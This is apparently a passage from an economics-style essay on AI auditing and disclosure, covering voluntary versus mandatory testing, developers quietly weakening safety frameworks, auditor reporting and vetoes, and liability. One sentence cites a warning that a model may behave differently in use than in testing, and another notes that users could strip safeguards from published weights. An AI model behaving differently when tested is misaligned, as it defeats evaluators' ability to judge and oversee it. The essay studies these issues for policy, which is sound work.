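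In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies can pay to learn how much harm their product is likely to cause, and customers can't see whether they have done so. Companies have more reason to test under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure, because they can withhold bad results and because customers suspect companies that don't test of hiding something and pay them less. With more testing, companies find and publish more good news, which helps customers buy products they would otherwise have avoided. But customers don't hear the bad news, and they judge untested products too harshly. Either rule can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which is better.

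Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, find, more paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is compulsory. The reason is easiest to see when testing is cheap. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result, so the seller has to test and publish to counter that assumption. Under a duty to disclose, silence shows that the seller hasn't tested, and buyers no longer suspect it of hiding a bad result.

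More testing isn't always desirable. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure gives too much incentive to acquire information, and favours compulsory disclosure for sellers. He distinguishes information that can raise the value of what is sold from mere foreknowledge. If safety scores could only change prices, testing would move money from low scorers to high scorers and waste the cost of the tests. But a developer can respond to a bad result by fixing the model or holding it back, so too little testing seems the more serious risk in AI, at least for severe dangers.

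A duty to test would remove the incentive to avoid testing. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and require mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. A fixed list of AI tests would probably have larger gaps, because new models can have capabilities that nobody thought to test for.

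A regulator might therefore require developers to publish results from a standard set of tests, and let them report exploratory results to it in confidence. A bad exploratory result would then do the developer less harm, but the public and rivals would depend on the regulator to act on it.

Who chooses the tests also matters. *Test Design* finds that when sellers decide what information to provide, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could make the market more efficient by raising the standard for a pass. If AI developers were required to test but could set their own pass mark, the result might be many certificates that provide little information.

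### What AI developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models and business practices. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The scores aren't fully comparable, because the 2025 edition used new indicators and included different companies. Wan and colleagues also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, whereas every company in the previous edition had submitted a report. But some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used in training.

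Wan and colleagues find that companies tend to disclose evaluations of both capabilities and risks, but outsiders often can't check either. Companies gave limited detail about their methods, often too little to reproduce the results, and only some let outside evaluators assess a model before release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model having seen the questions. The first premise of the unravelling argument therefore fails even where companies publish results.

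The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may be better than consumers at demanding and using information, which would fit the fourth premise, but these three companies may also have fewer commercial secrets to protect. The index records whether companies disclose something, not how well their models did, so it can't show whether companies that stay silent are hiding bad results.

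A published result can also mislead when a related result is left out. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report evaluations both before and after *mitigations*, which are safeguards such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. A model that refuses almost every request for help with a biological weapon may be unable to help, or it may be very capable, with only its safeguards preventing it from helping. In the second case, the company may be able to offer the model safely through its own servers, but publishing the weights would be dangerous because users could remove the safeguards. A model that complies with dangerous requests may do little harm if it lacks the ability to help, but its developer will need better safeguards for more capable successors.

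In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported test results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Anthropic reported results for versions of its models that seldom refused, without evaluating the safeguarded ones, and Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the safeguarded model. Outside evaluators also worked mainly with safeguarded versions. A sceptical reader would assume that the missing results were unfavourable, but in many cases the company may never have run the test, which is the situation in Dye's model.

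Companies can also be silent about changes to their published safety policies, known as safety frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared 12 pairs of successive versions. For eight pairs, the developer had published an account of the revision, such as a list of changes or an announcement. These eight revisions made 392 changes that affected what a commitment required. The accounts gave no hint of 30% of these changes, and for another 34% they gave only the general subject, not what had changed or in which direction.

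Across all 12 pairs, about 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Google DeepMind, for example, dropped a numerical benchmark from one of its thresholds for automated AI research while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions. Where companies gave an account of their changes, they failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

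Silence is still a fairly poor guide to the direction of a change. Excluding newly added commitments, weakenings made up 78% of all changes in these eight revisions and 82% of the changes not identified in the accounts. A reader who treated every omission as bad news would usually be right, but mainly because weakenings were common overall.

Zhu's numbers depend on difficult judgements about what counts as announcing a change. AI models did much of the classification and all of the independent checks. The checks often differed from the final classifications on whether an account had identified a change fully or only partly, but matched them much better on whether it had mentioned the change at all. Zhu also stresses that the results don't show intent, since the people who write a summary may only be describing the changes they worked on.

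The frameworks are public, so anyone can find the changes by comparing two versions line by line, but the effort this takes is an obstacle. California requires large developers to publish a materially modified framework within 30 days with a justification, and the EU's code of practice asks for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a company can meet both requirements without listing each change, and proposes a duty to list them. Such a list would also help external auditors who check whether companies follow their own policies, because an auditor who reads only the current version will mistake a weakened promise for the original one.

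People may not use fuller disclosure well. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which participants could do a task themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. One task was to spot fake hotel reviews. Some participants knew nothing about individual systems, others saw each system's accuracy, and a third group saw both each system's accuracy and a score for the quality of its data.

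With no information, participants delegated too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Seeing accuracy alone helped them avoid poor systems, and the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, but it was smaller when poor systems dominated the market. Participants with full information avoided the poor systems, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions even though the good systems were right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned around 20% less than they could have.

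The experimenters decided what each group could see, so the study did not test whether sellers would disclose voluntarily. It also covered only users' own losses, not harm to others. Within those limits, it suggests that a simple, reliable indicator can provide much of the benefit of full disclosure if someone other than the seller chooses it.

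## When an audit finding changes the developer's decision

An external auditor may have no power to punish a developer or stop a launch, and may only be able to report what it finds. Its findings can still sometimes change the developer's decision, because a developer that learns its model is probably dangerous has its own reasons not to release it.

In the numerical case from the first section, the developer prefers to hold the release if the probability of danger is above 20%, and the auditor prefers to hold it if the probability is above 5%, so they disagree only between 5% and 20%. An audit aligns the developer's decision with the auditor's objective if every possible result moves their estimate of the danger out of that range, because both then want to release or both want to hold.

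The condition applies to good results as well as bad ones. Even if a bad result always stops a launch, an audit can still fail the condition if a good result isn't reassuring enough for the developer to launch.

### Two tests compared

Test A, from the section on common values, flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Test B is less accurate, flagging 50% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Before either test, everyone thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and the developer would release it.

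| | No test | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger after an alarm | – | 47% | 21.7% |
| Danger after a clear result | – | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Developer's expected gain | 5.0 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Society's expected gain | −10.0 | 4.3 | −2.3 |

The developer and the auditor agree after either result from test A. They also agree after an alarm from test B, but the danger is then 21.7%, barely above the developer's threshold. After a clear result from test B, the danger is 6.5%, and the developer releases while the auditor would still hold.

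An audit finding can still greatly reduce society's expected loss without aligning the developer's decision with society's interests, as with test B. Of every 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous. Test B's alarms lead the developer to stop 50 of them, along with 180 of the 900 safe ones, and society's expected loss falls from 10 to 2.3.

Bayes' rule turns the condition into a requirement on a test's error rates. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A test result multiplies these odds by the ratio of its frequency among dangerous models to its frequency among safe ones. An alarm needs a ratio of at least 9/4, or 2.25, to raise the odds to the developer's threshold of 1 to 4. A clear result needs a ratio below 9/19, or about 0.47, to bring them below society's threshold of 1 to 19. Test A meets both requirements, with ratios of 8 and 0.22. Test B's ratios are 2.5 and 0.63,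 so its alarm meets the requirement but its clear result does not.

The two parties also differ in what they would pay for a test. Test A is worth 2.3 to the developer and 14.3 to society, so if it cost 5, the developer would refuse to pay for it even though society would benefit. Test B is worth 7.7 to society but only 0.2 to the developer, because after an alarm the developer is almost indifferent between releasing and holding. A developer's reluctance to pay for an audit is therefore weak evidence that the audit is useless.

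Competition makes this worse. If the developer loses 5 by holding because a rival takes the market, its threshold rises to 30%, as in the first section, and it releases even when test B raises an alarm. Test B then has no value to anyone, because neither of its results changes the decision. Test A still aligns the decision, since 47% is above 30%, but its value to the developer falls from 2.3 to about 1.5.

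All this assumes that the developer starts from the same estimate as the auditor and accepts the test's error rates. A developer that initially saw a 2% chance of danger would raise its estimate to only 14% after an alarm from test A, and would release the model. A developer that started at 10% but thought the test flagged half of all safe models would also release, since its estimate would rise only to 15%. A developer that cares about the danger may therefore still launch after an alarm because it distrusts the test.

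### When an honest result does harm

In the example so far, the developer would release if there were no audit. An honest audit result can then only help society, because it changes the decision only when the danger is above 20%, and at that level society also wants the developer to hold.

This protection disappears if the developer would otherwise hold. Suppose the model is riskier, with a 30% chance of being dangerous. Without a test, the developer holds, as society wants. A clear result from test A lowers the estimate to 8.7%. The developer then releases, and society's expected outcome falls from 0 to a loss of 5.1. A clear result from test B lowers the estimate only to 21%, so the developer still holds and no harm follows. Test A is more accurate, but it does harm here because a clear result persuades the developer to release while the remaining risk is still too high for society.

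When a developer already plans to hold back a model, an auditor asked to examine it should consider what would happen if the audit found no problems. If that would lead to a release the auditor opposes, the auditor needs a better test or some say in the decision.

### Exaggerating the danger

A cautious auditor who has run test B would like the developer to hold even after a clear result, so it might be tempted to report an alarm anyway. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker can make it without penalty and nobody can check it.

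If nobody can check the report, the auditor will claim an alarm every time. The developer knows this and learns nothing from the report, so its estimate stays at 10% and it releases. By exaggerating, the auditor loses everything that test B could have achieved, and society's expected loss returns to 10. With test A, the developer can believe the auditor, who has no reason to exaggerate because the developer would already do what the auditor wants after each result.

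*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the general case, in which an informed sender advises a receiver who then chooses an action. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges its observation falls in. The report tends to be more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

When the developer has only two options, the auditor can do no better than recommend one of them. Suppose an audit has five equally likely findings, which put the danger at 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 38%. An auditor with a 5% threshold will say "hold" after either of the last two. The developer infers an average danger of 22% and complies, although it would have released if it had known the finding was 6%. A more cautious auditor, with a threshold of 2.5%, would also say "hold" at 3%. The average would then be about 16%, and the developer would ignore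 the advice even when the finding was 38%.

Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, find the same pattern when a principal consults a biased expert about accepting a project. If the principal would reject by default, an expert who favours acceptance can persuade it only if the bias is small. Up to that limit, the outcome is the same as if the expert made the decision. If the principal would accept by default, it always takes the expert's recommendation to reject seriously, because the expert favours acceptance. By the same reasoning, a developer that intends to hold should believe a cautious auditor who recommends release.

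### Committing to a coarser report

An auditor may do better by committing in advance to a reporting rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the outcome truthfully. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so an investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to 30 convictions.

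Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result therefore implies a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts all 60, despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

An auditor with test B could likewise commit to issuing either a warning or an all-clear. The auditor's best rule is to warn after every alarm and after one in 26 clear results, chosen at random. A warning then implies a 20% chance of danger, which is just enough to make the developer hold. This reduces society's expected loss only from 2.3 to 2.2, because test B's alarm on its own was barely strong enough to make the developer hold.

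Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would give the sender a better result, so 2.2 is the smallest loss this auditor can achieve through communication alone. To reduce the loss further, somebody would have to improve the test, change the developer's payoffs or take the decision away from the developer.

Commitment helps more when the worst findings are strong. In the audit with five findings, suppose again that a rival raises the developer's threshold to 30%. Without commitment, the developer ignores every "hold", because it knows that the auditor would also say "hold" after a 6% finding. If the auditor can commit to saying "hold" after every 38% finding but only a third of the 6% findings, the findings behind a "hold" average exactly 30% and the developer complies.

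A coarser report also has drawbacks. A developer that receives the test B warnings is indifferent between releasing and holding, so it gains nothing from the audit and has no reason to pay for it. A small rise in the developer's threshold would make it ignore every warning. The auditor must also persuade the developer that it is following the rule, and a rule that randomly reports some clear results as warnings would be hard to defend in public.

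Simpler commitments are easier to believe. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of clinical trials, which researchers must register before enrolling anyone if they want major medical journals to consider the results. An AI auditor could similarly publish its tests and reporting rule before it gets access to a model. With test B, the ability to commit to plain honesty cuts the loss from 10 to 2.3, so it is worth far more than the ability to blur.

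### Holding a veto

An auditor with a veto doesn't need to persuade the developer. The table compares the options when the probability of danger before the audit is 10% and holding has no downside.

| What the auditor does | Society's expected gain with test A | Society's expected gain with test B |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Makes claims that nobody can check | 4.3 | −10.0 |
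| Commits to reporting every result | 4.3 | −2.3 |
| Commits to the best coarser report | 4.3 | −2.2 |
| Vetoes any release it opposes | 4.3 | 0.0 |

With test A, a veto adds nothing to an honest report, but with test B it lets the auditor stop every release, which is the best society can do with such a poor test.

These figures assume that the auditor wants what is best for society. Suppose instead that users would gain a further 20 from a safe release, which puts society's threshold at about 14%, but the auditor ignores this and keeps its 5% threshold. Test B's results, 21.7% and 6.5%, fall on either side of society's threshold, so a developer that learned the result and decided for itself would make the right choice each time, and society's expected gain would be 12.1. But the auditor vetoes the release even after a clear result, because 6.5% is still above its own threshold, and the gain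 falls to zero.

An auditor may also know less than the developer. Suppose that half of the models a developer proposes to release have a 1% chance of being dangerous and half have an 11% chance, and that only the developer can tell them apart. The average risk is 6%, so the auditor vetoes them all. This is better for society than releasing them all, but it gives up an expected gain of 8 on each of the safer models. If two-thirds of the models were safer, releasing them all would bring society an average gain of 1.3 per model. An auditor that mistakenly believed the split was even would do harm by vetoing them.

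Economists disagree about how often a less informed party should keep a veto. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that a principal typically does better to hand over the decision completely than to keep a veto, unless its conflict with the better-informed agent is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* shows that a veto can be better for any feasible degree of conflict if low-quality projects are common enough and the veto deters the agent from going ahead with them. The second result seems closer to the case of AI releases, where a veto is mainly meant to deter a few very harmful launches. But a developer chooses among many safeguards, and under a veto it may propose the ones most likely to be approved instead of those its evidence supports.

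The form of the veto matters if both sides have evidence. Garfagnini and colleagues find that decisions are worse when the agent and the principal must both vote to accept a project than when the agent recommends and the principal decides. The agent's vote makes a difference only if the principal also votes to accept, which it does when its own evidence is favourable, so the agent is willing to vote yes on weaker evidence. A developer that relies on an auditor to catch its mistakes might become less careful in the same way. Decisions are better when the principal follows the recommendation if its own evidence is inconclusive and overrules it if that evidence is strong.

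A veto may also lead to too much testing. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study who should control an approval process and apply their analysis to drug regulation. They find that if gathering evidence is costly enough, society does best by giving authority to the party that gathers it. A plausible reason is that an evaluator who doesn't pay for research has little incentive to stop asking for more. The risk of too much testing is a weak argument against a veto where a test costs little compared with a possible disaster.

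### Who should receive the finding

So far, only the developer has received the auditor's report. This suits an audit like test A, because the developer can act on the result immediately and has no reason to fear publicity. A developer that expects a published alarm to drive away customers may refuse to test at all, as in the earlier example of compulsory disclosure.

A confidential report achieves less when the developer's threshold is too high. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, noted in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) that auditors could make only non-binding recommendations at the time, and argued that regulators would need the power to enforce them. In the example, sending test B's result to a regulator without powers changes nothing, because it affects neither the developer's estimate nor its payoffs. A regulator that can stop a release would be in the same position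 as an auditor with a veto.

Telling rivals about an alarm can change the developer's choice if they face the same danger. Suppose two companies have used the same training method, and test B raises an alarm about it. Each would lose 5 by holding alone, so a company that expects its rival to release will release too. But if the rival has also seen the alarm and holds, the company loses nothing by holding. The threshold returns to 20%, and the company holds because the 21.7% estimate is above it. Both companies may therefore hold, although they might still both release if each expects the other to.

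Apollo Research suggests that auditors could discourage racing by sharing summaries that show other companies aren't cutting corners. This seems most likely to work for findings about safety. If a summary also reveals how capable each model is, companies may learn that they are close in capability, which in some races leads them to take fewer precautions.

Publishing an audit finding can change the developer's payoffs. In the case where holding costs 5, customers who hear of test B's alarm might buy less of the product. If this reduces the developer's gain from a safe release from 10 to below about 4.7, the developer will hold. Publication can therefore make the developer hold when a private report would not, but only if customers understand the alarm and care about it.

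### When better information leaves its owner worse off

The choice of recipient also matters because people who want to do harm can respond to a finding. A person deciding alone can't expect to lose from free information, since they can always ignore it. This isn't true in games, because other players may act differently once they know somebody has the information.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples in which an AI system advises a defender who faces an attacker. The adviser is truthful and its goal is to help the defender, so it could equally be a well-meaning auditor.

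In the first example, the world is in one of two equally likely states. The defender can guess which one or decline to guess, and the attacker chooses between two moves, L and R. Each cell gives the defender's payoff followed by the attacker's.

| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

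Without advice, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker expects this and plays R, and the defender gets 3. Now suppose the adviser privately tells the defender the state. The defender then guesses correctly, because a correct guess is worth 1 more than declining, whichever move the attacker makes. The attacker knows the defender has an adviser and switches to L, so the defender gets only 2. Keeping the finding confidential doesn't prevent this loss, because the attacker only needs to know that the defender has been told the state.

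In the second example, the adviser can publish verifiable evidence of whether the defender is strong or weak, which are equally likely. An attacker who doesn't know which will launch a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. If the defender is strong, the adviser publishes the evidence, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3. But if the adviser publishes nothing, the attacker now infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

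This is the unravelling argument from the previous section, with an attacker in place of customers. If an auditor published certificates for companies whose models are well protected against theft, thieves could learn to target the companies without them. Mattsson and colleagues note that the defender would avoid the loss in both examples if the adviser could commit to saying nothing. A security auditor might therefore do better to agree beforehand to report only to people who can fix the weaknesses.

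Another option is to publish selectively. In another example from the same paper, there are four equally likely states. Knowing the state helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. The defender wins half the time whether the adviser always publishes the state or never does, but three-quarters of the time if the adviser publishes it only when that helps the defender. An auditor could similarly publish weaknesses that users can guard against and withhold those that mainly help attackers, although many findings would probably help both.

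These constructed examples show that harm is possible, but not that it is common. Most of the harm in them comes from opponents who can adjust their plans. An audit of whether a model might cause an accident involves no attacker, so the examples give little reason to keep its results secret.

### How accurate a test must be

One might object that tests of AI systems miss too much for any of this to matter. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how often they miss dangerous capabilities. It places these capabilities on a scale from 0 to 10 and gives the tests a sensitivity at each level. Evaluators estimate a system's capability as the highest level that a test detects. The model assumes there are no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

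The chance of never detecting that a system has crossed a danger threshold is

exp(−*R*),

where *R* is the tests' sensitivity added up over all levels above the threshold. With a threshold at level 5 and a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level above it, *R* is 2.5 and the chance of a miss is about 8%. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built tests for more severe dangers, the chance rises to about 40%. If the threshold itself lies well beyond the point where testing drops off, the chance is over 80%. These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues explain that they could not infer sensitivities from real evaluations.

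The miss rates are still useful for checking the alignment condition. Suppose models above the threshold are dangerous and all others are safe. An alarm then proves the model is dangerous, so only clear results can cause disagreement. For two initial estimates of the danger, the table shows what a clear result implies and society's expected gain from the developer's decision.

| Dangerous models missed | Initial danger 10%: danger after clear result | Society's gain | Initial danger 30%: danger after clear result | Society's gain |
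|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | −10.0 | – | 0.0 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 7.1 | 4.1% | 1.3 |
| 40% | 4.3% | 1.4 | 15% | −15.8 |
| 80% | 8.2% | −6.2 | 26% | 0.0 |

A test doesn't have to be highly accurate to be useful for models that a developer would otherwise release. If a model initially has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a test can miss up to 47% of dangerous models and still align the developer's decision with society's interests. Even a test that misses 80% of them reduces society's loss. Apollo Research similarly argues that audits don't have to catch every flaw to be worthwhile.

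Riskier models need a much more sensitive test. When the initial probability of danger is 30%, a test must miss no more than about 12% of dangerous models to align the developer's decision. A test that misses 40% is worse than none, because a clear result leads the developer to release a model it would have held back. A test that misses 80% does no harm, but only because its clear result doesn't convince the developer. Apollo Research lists false confidence among the risks of auditing, and it does the most damage when a test is convincing enough to prompt a release but misses too many dangerous models.

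The real position may be less favourable than the table shows, for several reasons. False alarms weaken the evidence from an alarm, as they do in test B. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that a model may behave differently in use than it did in testing. The developer and the auditor may also both overestimate a test's sensitivity. The alignment condition ensures only that they agree given what they believe, so if they think the test misses 10% of dangerous models when it misses 40%, they will agree to release after a clear result and may both be wrong.

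Bova and colleagues also expect competition to reduce investment in new tests. Early spending could keep estimates accurate until models become more capable than the tests were designed to handle. They recommend splitting a limited budget between tests for dangers near the current level and tests for more severe ones. A developer may not choose this balance on its own, since even the highly useful test A is worth about six times as much to society as to the developer.

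## Audits backed by penalties, permits or liability

An audit finding can lead to a fine, a lost permit or a damages claim. These consequences change what the developer gains from a release, so they can resolve a conflict of aims that a report alone often leaves in place.

### Inspections and fines

Suppose a developer gains 6 by skipping a required safeguard. An audit detects the omission half the time, and the fine is 60. If the auditor inspects with probability *a*, skipping the safeguard costs the developer on average

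*a* × 0.5 × 60 = 30*a*.

The expected fine is at least 6 when *a* is 0.2 or more, so auditing one developer in five is enough to deter all of them. But if the regulator can collect only 10, the expected fine is never more than 5, and no audit rate deters the developer. A fine of 10 would be enough if audits covered every developer and caught at least 60% of omissions.

False accusations weaken deterrence because developers that comply also risk a fine. If auditors wrongly accuse 10% of the compliant developers they audit, skipping the safeguard raises the chance of a fine after an audit by only 40 percentage points, and the audit rate needed for deterrence rises from 20% to 25%.

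Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. Its equilibrium depends on whether the auditor can commit to an audit rate. If every developer complied, the auditor would save money by not inspecting, and developers would then skip safeguards. Suppose an audit costs the auditor 1 and catching an omission is worth 20. If the auditor can't commit to a rate, it inspects 20% of the time and developers skip the safeguard 10% of the time. Doubling the fine halves the audit rate but leaves the omission rate at 10%, because the omission rate depends on the auditor's costs and benefits. If the auditor can commit to inspecting slightly more than 20% of the time, developers always comply. A fixed inspection schedule with its own budget may therefore achieve more than a larger fine.

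### Why only some reports need checking

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies contracts in which one party knows an outcome and the other must pay to check it. Suppose a borrower's project returns between 0 and 100, and only the borrower sees how much. A loan contract can require a payment of 40 without a check. If the borrower claims to have less than 40, the lender pays for a check and takes the full return. A borrower with 70 gains nothing by claiming to have 30, and the lender pays for checks only when a borrower defaults.

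An AI auditor can save money in the same way by checking only the reports that bring the developer better treatment. Suppose 30 of 100 developers report that their models have a dangerous capability and accept costly restrictions, while the other 70 report no such capability. Only the 70 could gain from a false report. Auditing 20% of them takes 14 audits, compared with 20 if the auditor checked all 100 developers at the same rate. The saving is smaller than in lending, where most borrowers repay, because most developers in this example make the claim that needs checking. The saving would disappear if reporting a dangerous capability also attracted investors by making the model seem powerful, because the auditor would then have to check those reports too.

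### Liability for harm

A fine for skipping a safeguard works only if somebody has decided in advance which safeguards a model needs. Liability doesn't require this, because the developer pays according to the harm that occurs.

If the developer in the first section's numerical case must pay for the 150 of harm to outsiders, on top of the 40 it already loses, its release threshold falls from 20% to society's 5%. It then holds a model back if it estimates the danger at 7% from its private evidence, and releases the model if it estimates 3%. Nobody else has to see the evidence or know that it exists.

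This no longer works if the developer can't pay in full. If it can pay only 60 more than it already loses, its total loss is 100 and its threshold falls only to 10/110, or 9.1%. Liability is also weaker when courts can't trace the harm to the developer.

| Liability for the 150 of outside harm | Developer's release threshold | Range of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% to 20% |
| At most 60 | 9.1% | 5% to 9.1% |
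| All 150, but courts trace only half of cases | 8% | 5% to 8% |
| All 150 | 5% | None |

Audits can support liability by keeping records that help courts trace harm to a model. Liability can also make an audit more useful. In the previous section, a clear result from test B left the danger at 6.5%, and the developer released the model against the auditor's wishes. Full liability would make the developer hold the model back, as an auditor's veto would, but liability capped at 60 would not. Compulsory insurance could raise the amount available for damages, though the insurer would need its own way to assess the developer.

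Full liability doesn't remove the pressure from competitors. If holding back loses the developer 5 units to a rival, its threshold under full liability is 7.5%, while society's is still 5%. The charge would have to rise from 150 to 250 to close this gap. Full liability can also make a developer too cautious. If users gain a further 20 from a safe release, society's threshold rises to about 14%, but a developer that pays for all the harm and receives only part of the benefit still has a threshold of 5%. The developer whose liability is limited to 60 then has a threshold closer to society's.

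### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

A developer can misjudge how much it will have to pay. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies developers that are at least as optimistic as the rest of society about the harm their systems will do. A developer's beliefs are its private information, and the difference between its beliefs and society's persists even when both see the same evidence. The developer can release its system to a limited number of users, learn from what happens, and then decide whether to release it fully.

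A charge for realised harm works in this model if everyone has the same beliefs. It is too weak if the developer is more optimistic than society, because the developer doesn't expect to pay much. Suppose society puts the danger in the numerical case at 10% and the developer puts it at 4%. Under full liability the developer still releases, since 4% is below its threshold of 5%. To stop it, the regulator would have to charge more than 200 for harm of 150, and would need to know the developer's estimate to set that charge. No charge would stop a developer that was certain its AI model was safe.

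The regulator could instead charge the developer for the expected harm before the release. If it puts the danger at 6%, it charges 6% of 150, which is 9. At that level of danger, society would lose 2 on average from the release. A developer that puts the danger at 1% expects to gain 9.5 before the charge, so it pays the 9 and releases anyway. It underestimates its own losses as well as the harm to others. An extra charge of 2.5 would correct for this, but only for a developer with these beliefs. If the charge depended on developers' stated beliefs, they would all claim to agree with the regulator's estimate so that they would pay less.

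Optimism also distorts testing. A developer that expects good results sees a larger benefit in testing than society does, because it thinks a profitable full release will probably follow. Suppose that the chance of learning anything from a test equals the square root of the share of the population that takes part. The formula by Guerreiro and colleagues then gives a best share of

(Λ/2)²,

where Λ is the expected later gain from knowing the results, divided by the expected loss during the test, with both measured per user. If Λ is 0.4 for society, the test should cover 4% of the population. If it is 1 for the developer, the developer will want to test on 25%.

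Guerreiro and colleagues find that compulsory testing followed by regulatory approval works without liability. If the regulator is worried enough about a system, it first limits the number of users, then uses the test results to decide whether to permit a full release or order a withdrawal. Every developer wants at least as many users as society does, so they all go up to the limit, whatever they believe. The regulator needs only its own estimate of the harm.

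A harsh enough tax can achieve the same thing. In the second stage of the model, the regulator can take all the revenue from a system it considers harmful, which amounts to a ban. The paper notes that a tax that jumps suddenly at the permitted number of users would also work in the first stage. So whether a policy sets a hard limit or a gradual charge matters more than whether it is a rule or a tax.

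A hard limit also works when the developer has little money. In the 2025 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles show that if damages can't exceed a developer's revenue, the developer overvalues a release by exactly the expected harm beyond that amount. Charging for expected harm in advance still leads to the right decision about a full release, but the developer generally tests on too many users.

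The 2026 paper assumes that an optimistic developer simply disagrees with the regulator, rather than having evidence the regulator lacks. Its result depends largely on this assumption. In the previous section's example of a veto, the auditor blocked every model because only the developer could tell the safer half from the riskier half. Under full liability, the developer would release the safer half, and society would gain 4 per proposed model. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is small and courts can enforce damages. But a regulator cannot tell from a low risk estimate alone whether it comes from good evidence or wishful thinking.

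Testing followed by approval has other limits. If nobody can reverse a release, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, the regulator learns nothing it can use from the first stage and must rely on its existing estimate. In an older version of the paper, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), the developer also chooses how innovative its system will be. Testing and approval then no longer guarantee the best outcome, because the developer may choose the wrong level of innovation before the regulator sees anything.

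### Limits when the developer keeps learning

A regulator that approves systems based on test results has to see those results. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a developer that learns privately as it advances. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. Both start with the same estimate of the danger, but at any estimate the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does. Development is irreversible. The regulator looks for the payment scheme with the best worst-case result over every way the developer might learn.

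Under the best scheme, the developer pays a fixed fee to take part and nothing extra for each further step, but it must stop at a hard limit even if it has become more confident. Below the limit, the developer responds fully to what it learns. If it becomes worried enough to stop, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too.

The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a tax of 5 on each further stage lowers the developer's threshold in the numerical case from 20% to 10%, and the developer puts the danger at 9.9%. Each stage without an accident lowers its estimate slightly, to 9.8%, then 9.7%, so the developer never has a reason to stop. A regulator with a threshold of 5% would stop at each of these points. If the possible harm grows as the technology advances, the regulator's expected losses can grow without bound.

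The limit doesn't have to be permanent. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that if the regulator is learning too, it should tighten or relax the limit as its own estimate changes, and for no other reason. If a confident developer could win a higher limit by reporting good news, it would report good news whatever it had found. An external auditor's independent tests could inform the regulator's estimate without creating that incentive to misreport.

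The paper shows that a hard limit is better than a gradual tax in the worst case, but a regulator with a good idea of how developers learn might do better with a looser scheme. The paper doesn't compare a hard limit with liability, because the payments it considers can't depend on whether harm occurs.

### Tests that only compliant developers want to enter

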